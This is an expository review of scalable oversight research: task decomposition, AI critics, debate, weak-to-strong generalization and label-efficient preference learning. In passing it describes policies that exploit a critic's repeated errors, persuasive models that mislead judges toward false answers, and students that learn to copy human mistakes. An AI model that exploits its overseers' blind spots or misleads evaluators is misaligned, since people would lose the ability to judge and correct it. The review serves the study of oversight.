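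The main objection to decomposition is that correct answers to every part can still add up to a wrong answer. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A model given only that passage reported a marriage proposal.

A worse problem can arise when a detail becomes important only later in the book. Suppose chapter 3 of a detective novel mentions that the gardener is left-handed, and the last chapter identifies the murderer by this fact. A summary of chapter 3 can omit the fact and still be good, so a labeller who has read only that chapter is right to approve it. The labeller who judges the final summary can't notice the omission, because the fact no longer appears in the text being summarised. More careful labellers would not have helped, since each one judged their own part correctly.

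A designer could add judgments about how the passages relate to one another, but 100 passages form 4,950 pairs, and some themes run through many passages. Wu and colleagues describe a book that gradually suggests love or resentment through details too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

Errors in the parts also accumulate. If each round of summarising keeps an important event 90 per cent of the time, the event remains after three rounds 73 per cent of the time. Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level. Training on tasks from the whole tree did no better than training on tasks from its first branch.

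Newer systems let the model choose how to divide the task. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains agents that delegate subtasks to copies of themselves, and points out that rewarding solved subtasks doesn't show whether they were the right subtasks to set. The agent writes a rubric for each subtask before the copy begins, so it can't fit the criteria to the result, and models do all the judging.

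Dividing the work into steps has worked best where each step has a checkable answer. A *process reward model* scores the steps of an argument, not only its conclusion. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for such models comes mainly from mathematics and code, and open-ended work often lacks the labels they need.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which participants checked the work of AI agents. With the usual display of the agent's steps, they missed small but important errors. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The participants' confidence would therefore be a misleading guide to which of their labels to trust.

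*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides supervision among experts in different fields for tasks that are hard to split into subtasks. Each expert only rules out answers within their own field, and the model learns from these partial labels. For example, a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may still know that it isn't heart failure.

### Pointing out flaws

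A model can also help by writing a *critique*, a comment that identifies a flaw in an answer. This assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. A labeller might have to read a whole article to discover that a summary gives the wrong date, but once a critique points out the date, the labeller only has to find the relevant sentence in the article.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers listed as many flaws as they could, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50 per cent more flaws and took little extra time. The share of model-written summaries they criticised rose from 54 to 78 per cent, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

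Labellers might have accepted whatever the model suggested. To check for this, the team had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw and then judge whether the reported flaws were real.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

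Labellers reported more flaws overall, but the share of valid reports barely changed. The figures imply that false reports rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

A critique can help the evaluator only if it describes the flaws the model has detected. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could describe the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers saw no clear sign that describing flaws was catching up with recognising them. A model may therefore have information about an answer that its critique does not give to the evaluator.

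*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to the critic itself, producing CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews code. To get examples with known errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. The contractors checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then rated several critiques of the altered code. These ratings were used to train the reward model.

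Critics that report more problems catch more real bugs, but they also report more bugs that don't exist and more trivial complaints. The team controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and selecting the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages that the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ determines how much length counts. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with four comments and another scores 1.4 with seven. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the shorter one wins by 2.4 to 2.1, but with $\lambda = 0.3$ the longer one wins by 3.5 to 3.2. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

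Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases when the code contained errors ChatGPT had made naturally. The model also caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, though they were sometimes unfamiliar with a particular software library.

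People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. They found about as many problems as the model did by itself, but their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints because they often deleted the model's comments. People working alone still raised the fewest false alarms, so whether working with the model is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

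McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second labeller gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of answers first rated flawless. The comparison overstates the benefit, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers that the critic had objected to, and convincing but false critiques would also increase it.

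The most serious objection is that a critic can replace scattered human errors with consistent ones. McAleese and colleagues raise this possibility, and a policy could learn to exploit any error that the critic makes repeatedly. They did not train policies with and without the critic's help, because it was too expensive. The experiment shows that people find more bugs with a critic, but it does not test whether training on the resulting labels produces better code.

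A critic could make people's errors more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper based on one AI-written critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI system gave its own critique an 8 and found nothing wrong with it. Four ratings can't establish a general effect, but agreement among people who have all read the same critique is weak evidence that the critique is right.

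Larger tests with people have given mixed results. McAleese and colleagues cite work by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model answered test questions more accurately than the people or the model alone. In two studies, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for the kinds of help it tested. The participants knew that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". A person who accepts every answer from such a system will already be right most of the time, so it is hard for help to improve accuracy.

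### Arguing before a judge

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. It assumes that defending a true answer is easier than defending a false one when an equally capable opponent can reply.

In the original debate proposal, the judge needs to evaluate only part of the argument. Suppose one model claims to have added up 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to check the total. The opponent disputes it, so the first model must give a separate total for each half of the list. If the overall total is wrong, either at least one half's total is also wrong or the two don't add up to it. The opponent picks a wrong half, the first model divides that half in two, and they continue until one number is left. After ten rounds, the judge has checked ten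 small additions and one number.

Debate lets a judge settle questions that would take far too long to work through alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the formal result that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with limited memory, but may need an enormous amount of time.

This reasoning assumes the opponent knows which half is wrong. In a real argument with hundreds of steps, an honest model may know the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. *The Oversight Game* mentions a 2025 variant, prover-estimator debate, in which this repeated division remains reliable under stated conditions.

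Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a looser version in which the judge reads the whole debate. The debaters, but not the judge, had read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. For each question about the story, one debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. A program marked which quotations appeared in the story, and the judge was told to trust only those.

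In a comparison setup the researchers call *consultancy*, judges questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer. That answer was wrong half the time.

| Correct answers | People as judges | Models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In a separate study, people who could read the story scored about 89 per cent, although Khan and colleagues expected a higher score on the questions they had selected. Human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions. When they judged wrongly, it was usually because the debater defending the correct answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

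The team also made the arguments more persuasive through best-of-n sampling, using another model to predict which argument the judge would prefer. This made model judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. In the debates, greater persuasiveness helped models more when they were defending the right answer. This matters for reinforcement learning, because optimising for a judge's approval can otherwise reward misleading arguments.

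Several earlier experiments found no benefit from debate. Khan and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which debates with one or two turns of human-written arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got no positive results when language models debated on the same kind of reading task that Khan and colleagues used a year later.

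The positive result also depended heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Many judged goals have no comparable source to settle the answer. The debaters' only advantage was access to the text, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they can reason better than the judge.

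People may not favour the truth much without such evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own view, language models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. True claims also had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was a model than when it was a person. Each conversation had a single persuader, so the setup resembles consultancy more than debate. The results suggest that in a debate the opponent has to supply most of the protection against false claims.

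Newer experiments found that debate helps human judges, though less than it did in the reading task. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with different prior beliefs to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3 per cent. Model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

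In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges first answered from their own knowledge, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. The study also reports a benefit on related topics, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is not evidence of a real improvement. Weaker AI judges did not correct themselves in the same way.

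Yet *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when model judges use debate to produce rewards. The judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict becomes a training label. This is closer to how a developer would use debate, and the judge evaluates a proposed answer rather than having to abandon an earlier belief, which may explain the different result.

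### How oversight changes as the gap grows

A method that works for models slightly stronger than the evaluator may fail for much stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measured this with models in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a wargame. It rates ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a difference of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven.

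The study then calculated how often a chain of models could oversee a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Each model in the chain that passes oversight helps oversee a stronger one, much as in recursive reward modelling.

| Game | Successful oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

Debate did best, but it still failed almost half the time, and all four success rates fell further for stronger systems. The percentages depend on the rules of each game and on a theoretical model of the chain, so they don't predict how often oversight would fail in practice. They do show that adding intermediate overseers may not solve the problem. *The Oversight Game* cites separate work from 2024 in which weak model judges could oversee stronger models in some settings, but not when the gap between them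 was too large.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Decomposition, critique and debate are all meant to improve the evaluator's verdicts. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead left the verdicts flawed and tested whether a stronger model could learn the intended task from them. They hoped that the stronger model already had the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so the verdicts would only need to indicate which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code may already be able to recognise whether code follows the user's instructions.

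Researchers at OpenAI used small models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. A large model, the *student*, learned from those labels. A second copy of the large model learned from correct labels, and its performance served as a ceiling for the student's. Comparing the two helps show whether a poor result comes from the labels or from the student, because if the second copy does well, the large model can learn the task.

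The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent, the PGR is $12/30 = 0.4$. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

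On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the PGR was above 40 per cent when the gap in ability was small and near zero with the weakest supervisors. The student did worst at predicting people's choices between ChatGPT answers, which is the job of a reward model, and usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap. With the supervisor and ceiling in the example above, that would mean an accuracy of 63 per cent. Predicting these choices is the task most relevant to judged goals, but the team did not train a policy against the resulting reward models.

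Training teaches the student to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every error and end with a PGR of 0. Weak supervision therefore works only as long as the student learns the task better than it learns the errors.

Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of questions with two possible answers, a perfect student would agree with it 70 per cent of the time. A student that agrees 80 per cent of the time must have copied at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. In the experiments, agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the gap in ability was large, students also tended to improve at first and then get worse within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best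 moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the reward-model task, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

One remedy adds a loss term that reinforces the student's confident answers, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the method assumes the student's confident answers are usually right, and on some tasks it helped little or made results worse. Another remedy trains a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. This worked better for chess than training the largest model directly on the weakest one's labels, but it brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the reward-model task.

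Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. But Burns and colleagues warn that large models may find small models' mistakes hard to imitate, while future models are likely to know human behaviour, including human mistakes, very well. A student could then learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. The large models had also learned from text written by people who could do these tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to elicit than they would be for work beyond human ability.

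Later studies, which also use models in place of people, support these concerns. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) finds larger gains when the supervisor and student are close in size. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's mistakes. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can outperform its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

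### When the judge shares the policy's mistakes

A critic, an opposing debater or an AI judge can correct a mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake itself. Suppose a policy and its judge are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent. If half of their errors coincide, both are wrong on 5 per cent, and the judge is likely to approve those answers. If a newer policy and judge are each wrong on 6 per cent of questions, but 80 per cent of their errors coincide, both are wrong on 4.8 per cent. The newer policy makes far fewer mistakes, but its judge misses almost as many as in the 5 per cent case.

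*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable, so the second pair in the example may be closer to the trend than the first.

Shared mistakes are a particular concern for debates between copies of one model, as in the main experiment by Khan and colleagues. If neither copy knows that a premise is false, neither will challenge it, and the judge will see both sides agree on the error. Using models from different developers may reduce the overlap in their mistakes, but the designer can measure that overlap only on questions with known answers. For judged goals, the designer has to assume that the overlap is similar or have people check a sample of the answers on which the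 models agree.

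## How many judgments training needs

Even developers who rely on AI judges have to collect some human judgments, if only to check the AI judges. The *label efficiency* of a training method is how much the policy improves per human judgment. Statisticians use a related measure, *sample complexity*, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines as the minimum number of samples needed to keep the error below a chosen threshold with high probability. Sharp bounds on sample complexity exist only for fairly simple problems. Language model researchers usually compare how many labels two methods need to reach the same measured quality.

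A developer can increase the number of attempts and the amount of computing without collecting more labels. For example, a policy can write sixteen answers to a prompt, and a person can compare only two of them. This takes eight times as many attempts as writing two answers, plus some computing to choose the pair, but it still uses only one label. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the prices of labels and computing. In the Atari experiments of 2017, labelling and computing cost similar amounts, so there was little reason to spend much more on one to save the other. When doctors must judge the answers, labels cost more, so it makes sense to use far more computing per label.

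### The information in one judgment

Information theory measures how much a message tells its receiver in *bits*. One bit is what a yes-or-no answer provides if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If "yes" had probability $p$, the answer provides on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. A choice between two answers therefore carries at most 1 bit, however long the rater spent reading them. It carries less if the reward model could already predict it. When the reward model correctly gives one answer a 95 per cent chance of being chosen, the choice provides only 0.29 bit on average.

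Raters' mistakes reduce the information further. Two raters usually agree about 73 per cent of the time. If all their disagreements are random mistakes, each rater is right about 84 per cent of the time, and each judgment provides $1-H(0.84)$, or about 0.36 bit, of information on which answer is really better. At that rate, 200,000 comparisons contain about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, roughly the size of a text file with 1,500 English words.

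A verifiable reward of 1 or 0 also provides at most one bit of information, and often far less, because the result is easy to predict when a task is much too hard or much too easy.

| Share of attempts that pass | Average information per attempt (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

At a pass rate of 1 per cent, a pass provides 6.6 bits of information, but the policy needs about a hundred attempts to get one, and each failure provides only about 0.014 bit.

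In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared pass-or-fail rewards with *pre-training*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. In pre-training, the model learns from every token, because its prediction can be compared with the token that actually comes next. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can predict much of the text, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of the training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to write an entire attempt before it receives at most one bit.

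| Training | Information per token (bits) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | Up to 16 |
| Pre-training, for most of its length | About 3 |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts of 10,000 tokens | Under 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning, attempts of a million tokens | Under 0.000001 |

For the longest tasks, reinforcement learning therefore provides around a millionth as much information for the same computing. Ord's best guess is that this is why it makes models very good at the tasks they train on without making them much better at everything else.

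These figures are upper limits, and Ord points out that a model may not absorb all the information it receives. A reward with several levels for partial success can also carry more than 1 bit. Ord also raises the most important objection, that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in a web page concerns which words its author chose, while a test result always concerns the task. A model that already knows several ways to solve a problem may need only a few bits to learn which one to use. This probably explains how a single file of human choices can visibly change the behaviour of a model with billions of weights.

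Ord's argument is about computing, not labels, since a longer attempt uses more tokens but still needs only one judgment. A reward model can supply the scores that training needs, but those scores can't contain more information about what the raters want than their labels and the model's earlier training provide. To learn more about the raters, the developer has to buy more labels or make each one more informative.

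### Collecting judgments while the policy learns

The choice of which answers people compare is the easiest thing to improve. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how many judgments this can save. They trained a 9-billion-weight Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. For each prompt, the training method picked two answers and learned which one the rater chose. The team compared four ways of collecting these choices.

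| Method | When the policy learns | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the choices are in | Two random answers from the original policy |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices, starting again from the original weights | Two random answers from the latest policy |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two random answers out of sixteen from the current policy |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The most informative pair out of sixteen answers from the current policy |

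Offline collection wastes labels because the original policy's answers become less relevant as the policy improves. Periodic collection resembles the weekly retraining that Bai and colleagues used at Anthropic. Shorter periods work better, but each period requires training a new reward model and a new policy. Online collection avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models slightly after each batch.

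Earlier online methods tended to get better for a while and then collapse, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but produced weaker policies. They prevented it with a small change to the policy-gradient signal. For an answer $Y$ compared with another answer $Y'$, they use

$$\Psi=\hat P(Y \text{ preferred to } Y')-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

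where $\hat P$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, the *affirmative nudge*. Suppose the reward model gives $Y$ a 60 per cent chance of winning. Without the nudge, $\Psi$ is +0.10 for $Y$ and −0.10 for $Y'$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the values are +0.11 and −0.09, so training encourages the better answer slightly more than it discourages the worse one. A plausible reason why this helps is that lowering an answer's probability has to raise the probability of other text, which may be worse. The method also charges the policy for drifting, as a KL penalty does, but it measures the drift from a moving average of the policy's recent weights instead of from a frozen copy.

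Information-directed collection also needs an estimate of how uncertain the reward model's predictions are. The 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues used three separate networks for this. Asghari and colleagues instead added 100 small networks to a single language model, which increased its size by less than 5 per cent. Each small network has a fixed part with random weights and a part that learns from the choices. Where there is plenty of data, the learning parts can correct for the random ones, and the 100 predictions converge. Elsewhere the random parts keep the predictions apart, so a wide spread shows that data is scarce.

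For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen answers, which form 120 possible pairs. The 100 networks predict the winner of every pair, and the rater then compares the pair for which their predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", where the rater's choice shows which classification they prefer, and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

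With information-directed collection, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the quality that offline training reached after 200,000. The researchers say earlier work on choosing comparisons had reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of prompts. Using fewer labels required generating more answers. For each labelled prompt, the online method's policy updates use sixteen answers to that prompt and sixteen to an unlabelled one. If the information-directed version follows the same schedule, 20,000 labels involve about 640,000 answers.

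The reward model was essential to the online method's performance. When the team instead updated the policy directly from each choice, without a reward model, the best version did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online method. This may be because a direct update, like DPO, learns only from labelled pairs. The team tested only some of the possible direct methods, so a better one may exist.

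### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices collected by their method would match a billion collected offline, a gain of 1,000 times. Nobody has run this experiment. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's *win rate*, the average probability that the rater prefers the trained policy's answer to the original policy's:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

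Here $n$ is the number of choices, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. A larger $b$ means the win rate approaches 100 per cent faster. The largest dataset in the experiment had 200,000 choices, so the projection extends the new method's curve by a factor of at least 5 and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

A small error in the fit would greatly change the result. Going from 20,000 to a million choices multiplies the new method's data by 50. If the matching offline number grows from 200,000 to a billion, a factor of 5,000, the new method's $b$ must be about 2.2 times the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the same formula would give a gain of about 230 times at a million choices, instead of 1,000. The curves could also level off for reasons that aren't visible in the early data.

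The tenfold gain was measured with a simulated rater instead of people. The rater was a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model than the policy. It gave each pair a Bradley-Terry probability, which a program then used to draw the winner at random. The simulated choices include mistakes, but not the ones people make when they get tired, change their standards or interpret the task differently from their colleagues. The choices also fit exactly the model of choice that the training method assumes.

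The same simulated rater measured the final win rates, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn to produce answers this rater prefers, including any it prefers by mistake. A method that learns the rater's preferences from a tenth of the labels might also find the rater's weaknesses sooner. Testing this would require people, or at least a different judge, to evaluate the finished policies.

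Collecting the choices from people would also be slow. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and each round can't begin until the models have learned from the last one. If each round took half a working day, the process would take more than half a year. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), developers often assemble comparisons in large batches beforehand because coordinating human labellers is costly.

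### Choosing which answers to compare

*Active learning* means choosing comparisons by their expected value to the learner. Several other teams have tried it with language models, with conflicting results. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that adaptive choices clearly beat random ones when human labels are scarce.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested different rules for choosing which two answers to compare. For each prompt, 30 open language models wrote answers, a rule picked two, and an AI judge chose the better one. The team then used each set of comparisons to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain in average benchmark score over the starting model, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

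| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large model's answer against a small model's, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training the policy on the most uncertain comparisons worked less well than training it on random ones. Comparing two strong answers of almost equal quality is hard, but the resulting preference gives the policy little useful signal. Pairs with a large difference in quality give a clearer one. With 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs, the policy did better than with 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full set.

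The rule in the last row assumes that the large model's answer is better, so it uses no judgments, yet it produced the best policy. This result is a reason for caution about what such benchmarks measure. Much of the rule's advantage came from one test of chat quality, and it did worse with two other training methods. It was also the worst rule for reward models, probably because the answers always came from the same two models.

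These results are consistent with those of Asghari and colleagues, who saved labels by asking people about uncertain pairs, because their method used those pairs to teach the reward model. For the policy, it added pairs made up of the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, which also differ widely in quality. With a separate reward model, a developer can ask people about one set of pairs and train the policy on another, whereas DPO has to use the same pairs for both.

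Other teams found smaller benefits or none. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an active method, using an online version of DPO to train four models of up to 7 billion weights. The chosen pairs gave no consistent gain in win rate, and choosing them made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The active method's clearest benefit was for one 2-billion-weight model, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs but stayed almost unchanged with chosen ones.

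Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a capable policy's own answers are already informative. The 30 models used by Melikidze and colleagues differed far more in quality than several answers from one policy would, so there was more to gain from choosing pairs well. Oh and colleagues tested only one way of choosing pairs, so their result doesn't rule out better ones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, encourage the policy to write kinds of answers that past comparisons have covered poorly. After three rounds, their policy won 41.6 per cent of comparisons on a standard chat test, against 36.1 per cent for online DPO and 40.1 per cent for the best earlier method of this kind. Reward models or AI judges supplied the training preferences in both studies.

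A method that seeks out uncertainty can repeatedly make the wrong comparison. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three possible answers, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. Suppose the data don't establish how the two poor answers compare with the good one, so the method favours the poor answers because they might be better. It then compares them with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the good one. The uncertainty remains, so the method favours them again.

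Li and Yan prove that one published method has at least a 16 per cent chance of staying in this trap for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the method allows and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11,000 comparisons. They propose comparing an answer from the newest policy with one from the previous version, so that each comparison tests the latest change. The proof covers a small, fixed set of answers, and nobody has shown how often language models fall into such a trap.

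### Learning from written feedback

The 1-bit limit applies only to choices between two answers. A rater who has read an answer closely enough to reject it often knows what is wrong with it and can explain this in a written comment. Turning that comment into a change in the policy's weights is difficult.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the policy as its own teacher. The policy first writes an answer. The same model then reads the question, the feedback and its original answer, and recalculates how probable each token of that answer is. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

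$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before the token. In one example, the policy writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the token that includes $n$ from 0.8 to 0.2. Its advantage is then $\log 0.25\approx-1.39$, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have an advantage near zero. A pass-or-fail reward would have given every token in the answer the same advantage.

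The team tested this on programming problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way solved 48.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 41.2 per cent when trained with GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On very hard problems, it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem until one attempt succeeds, whereas the team's method can use the error message from every failure.

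The method can also train a model without written feedback, by showing it one of its own successful answers alongside a failed one. Average accuracy on scientific questions and software tool use was 70.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 per cent for GRPO, but GRPO was ahead in biology after five hours of training with both models tested.

These savings are in attempts, not human labels, because programs wrote the error messages. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to goals that need judgment, because its tasks include creative writing, though an AI judge wrote the critiques. The policy writes an answer, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers mainly taught it to revise well, which doesn't help a user who wants a good first answer. The team therefore trained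 the policy to produce the revised answer from the original prompt alone.

Song and colleagues score each revision against the average first answer. If a quarter of first answers succeed and all the revisions do, each revision has an advantage of 0.75. If training instead compared each revision with the average revision, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the corrections. In a second method, the policy also learns to predict the critiques. Both methods did better than training on rewards alone in reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

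Neither study shows that a developer should pay people to write comments. If a comparison takes a rater 30 seconds and a useful comment takes two minutes, the comment has to improve the policy four times as much to be an equally efficient use of the rater's time. That seems likely for a long program with one faulty line and less likely for two short jokes. A wrong comment could also do more damage than a wrong choice, because it specifies which part of the output to change.

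### What expert judgments cost

Label efficiency matters most when only an expert can judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where each label may require specialist knowledge and careful thought.

Long answers make expert review expensive. The programmers who looked for bugs in the CriticGPT study spent about 50 minutes on each example. At that speed, 20,000 judgments would take almost 17,000 hours and 200,000 would take almost 170,000. If the experts charged $100 an hour, a method that needed 20,000 judgments instead of 200,000 would cut the cost from about $17 million to $1.7 million. For judgments that take 30 seconds at $15 an hour, the same reduction would save only about $22,500, and the extra computing the method requires might cost that much.

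An expert can still cost less per bit of information. Suppose an expert picks the better of two medical answers 90 per cent of the time and a layperson does so 60 per cent of the time. By the formula above, the expert's choice carries 0.53 bit and the layperson's 0.03, so the expert provides more information per dollar even at ten times the price. A layperson may be just as reliable when the two answers differ only in clarity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, therefore treats choosing the rater and choosing the comparison as one problem, and describes methods that select both together.

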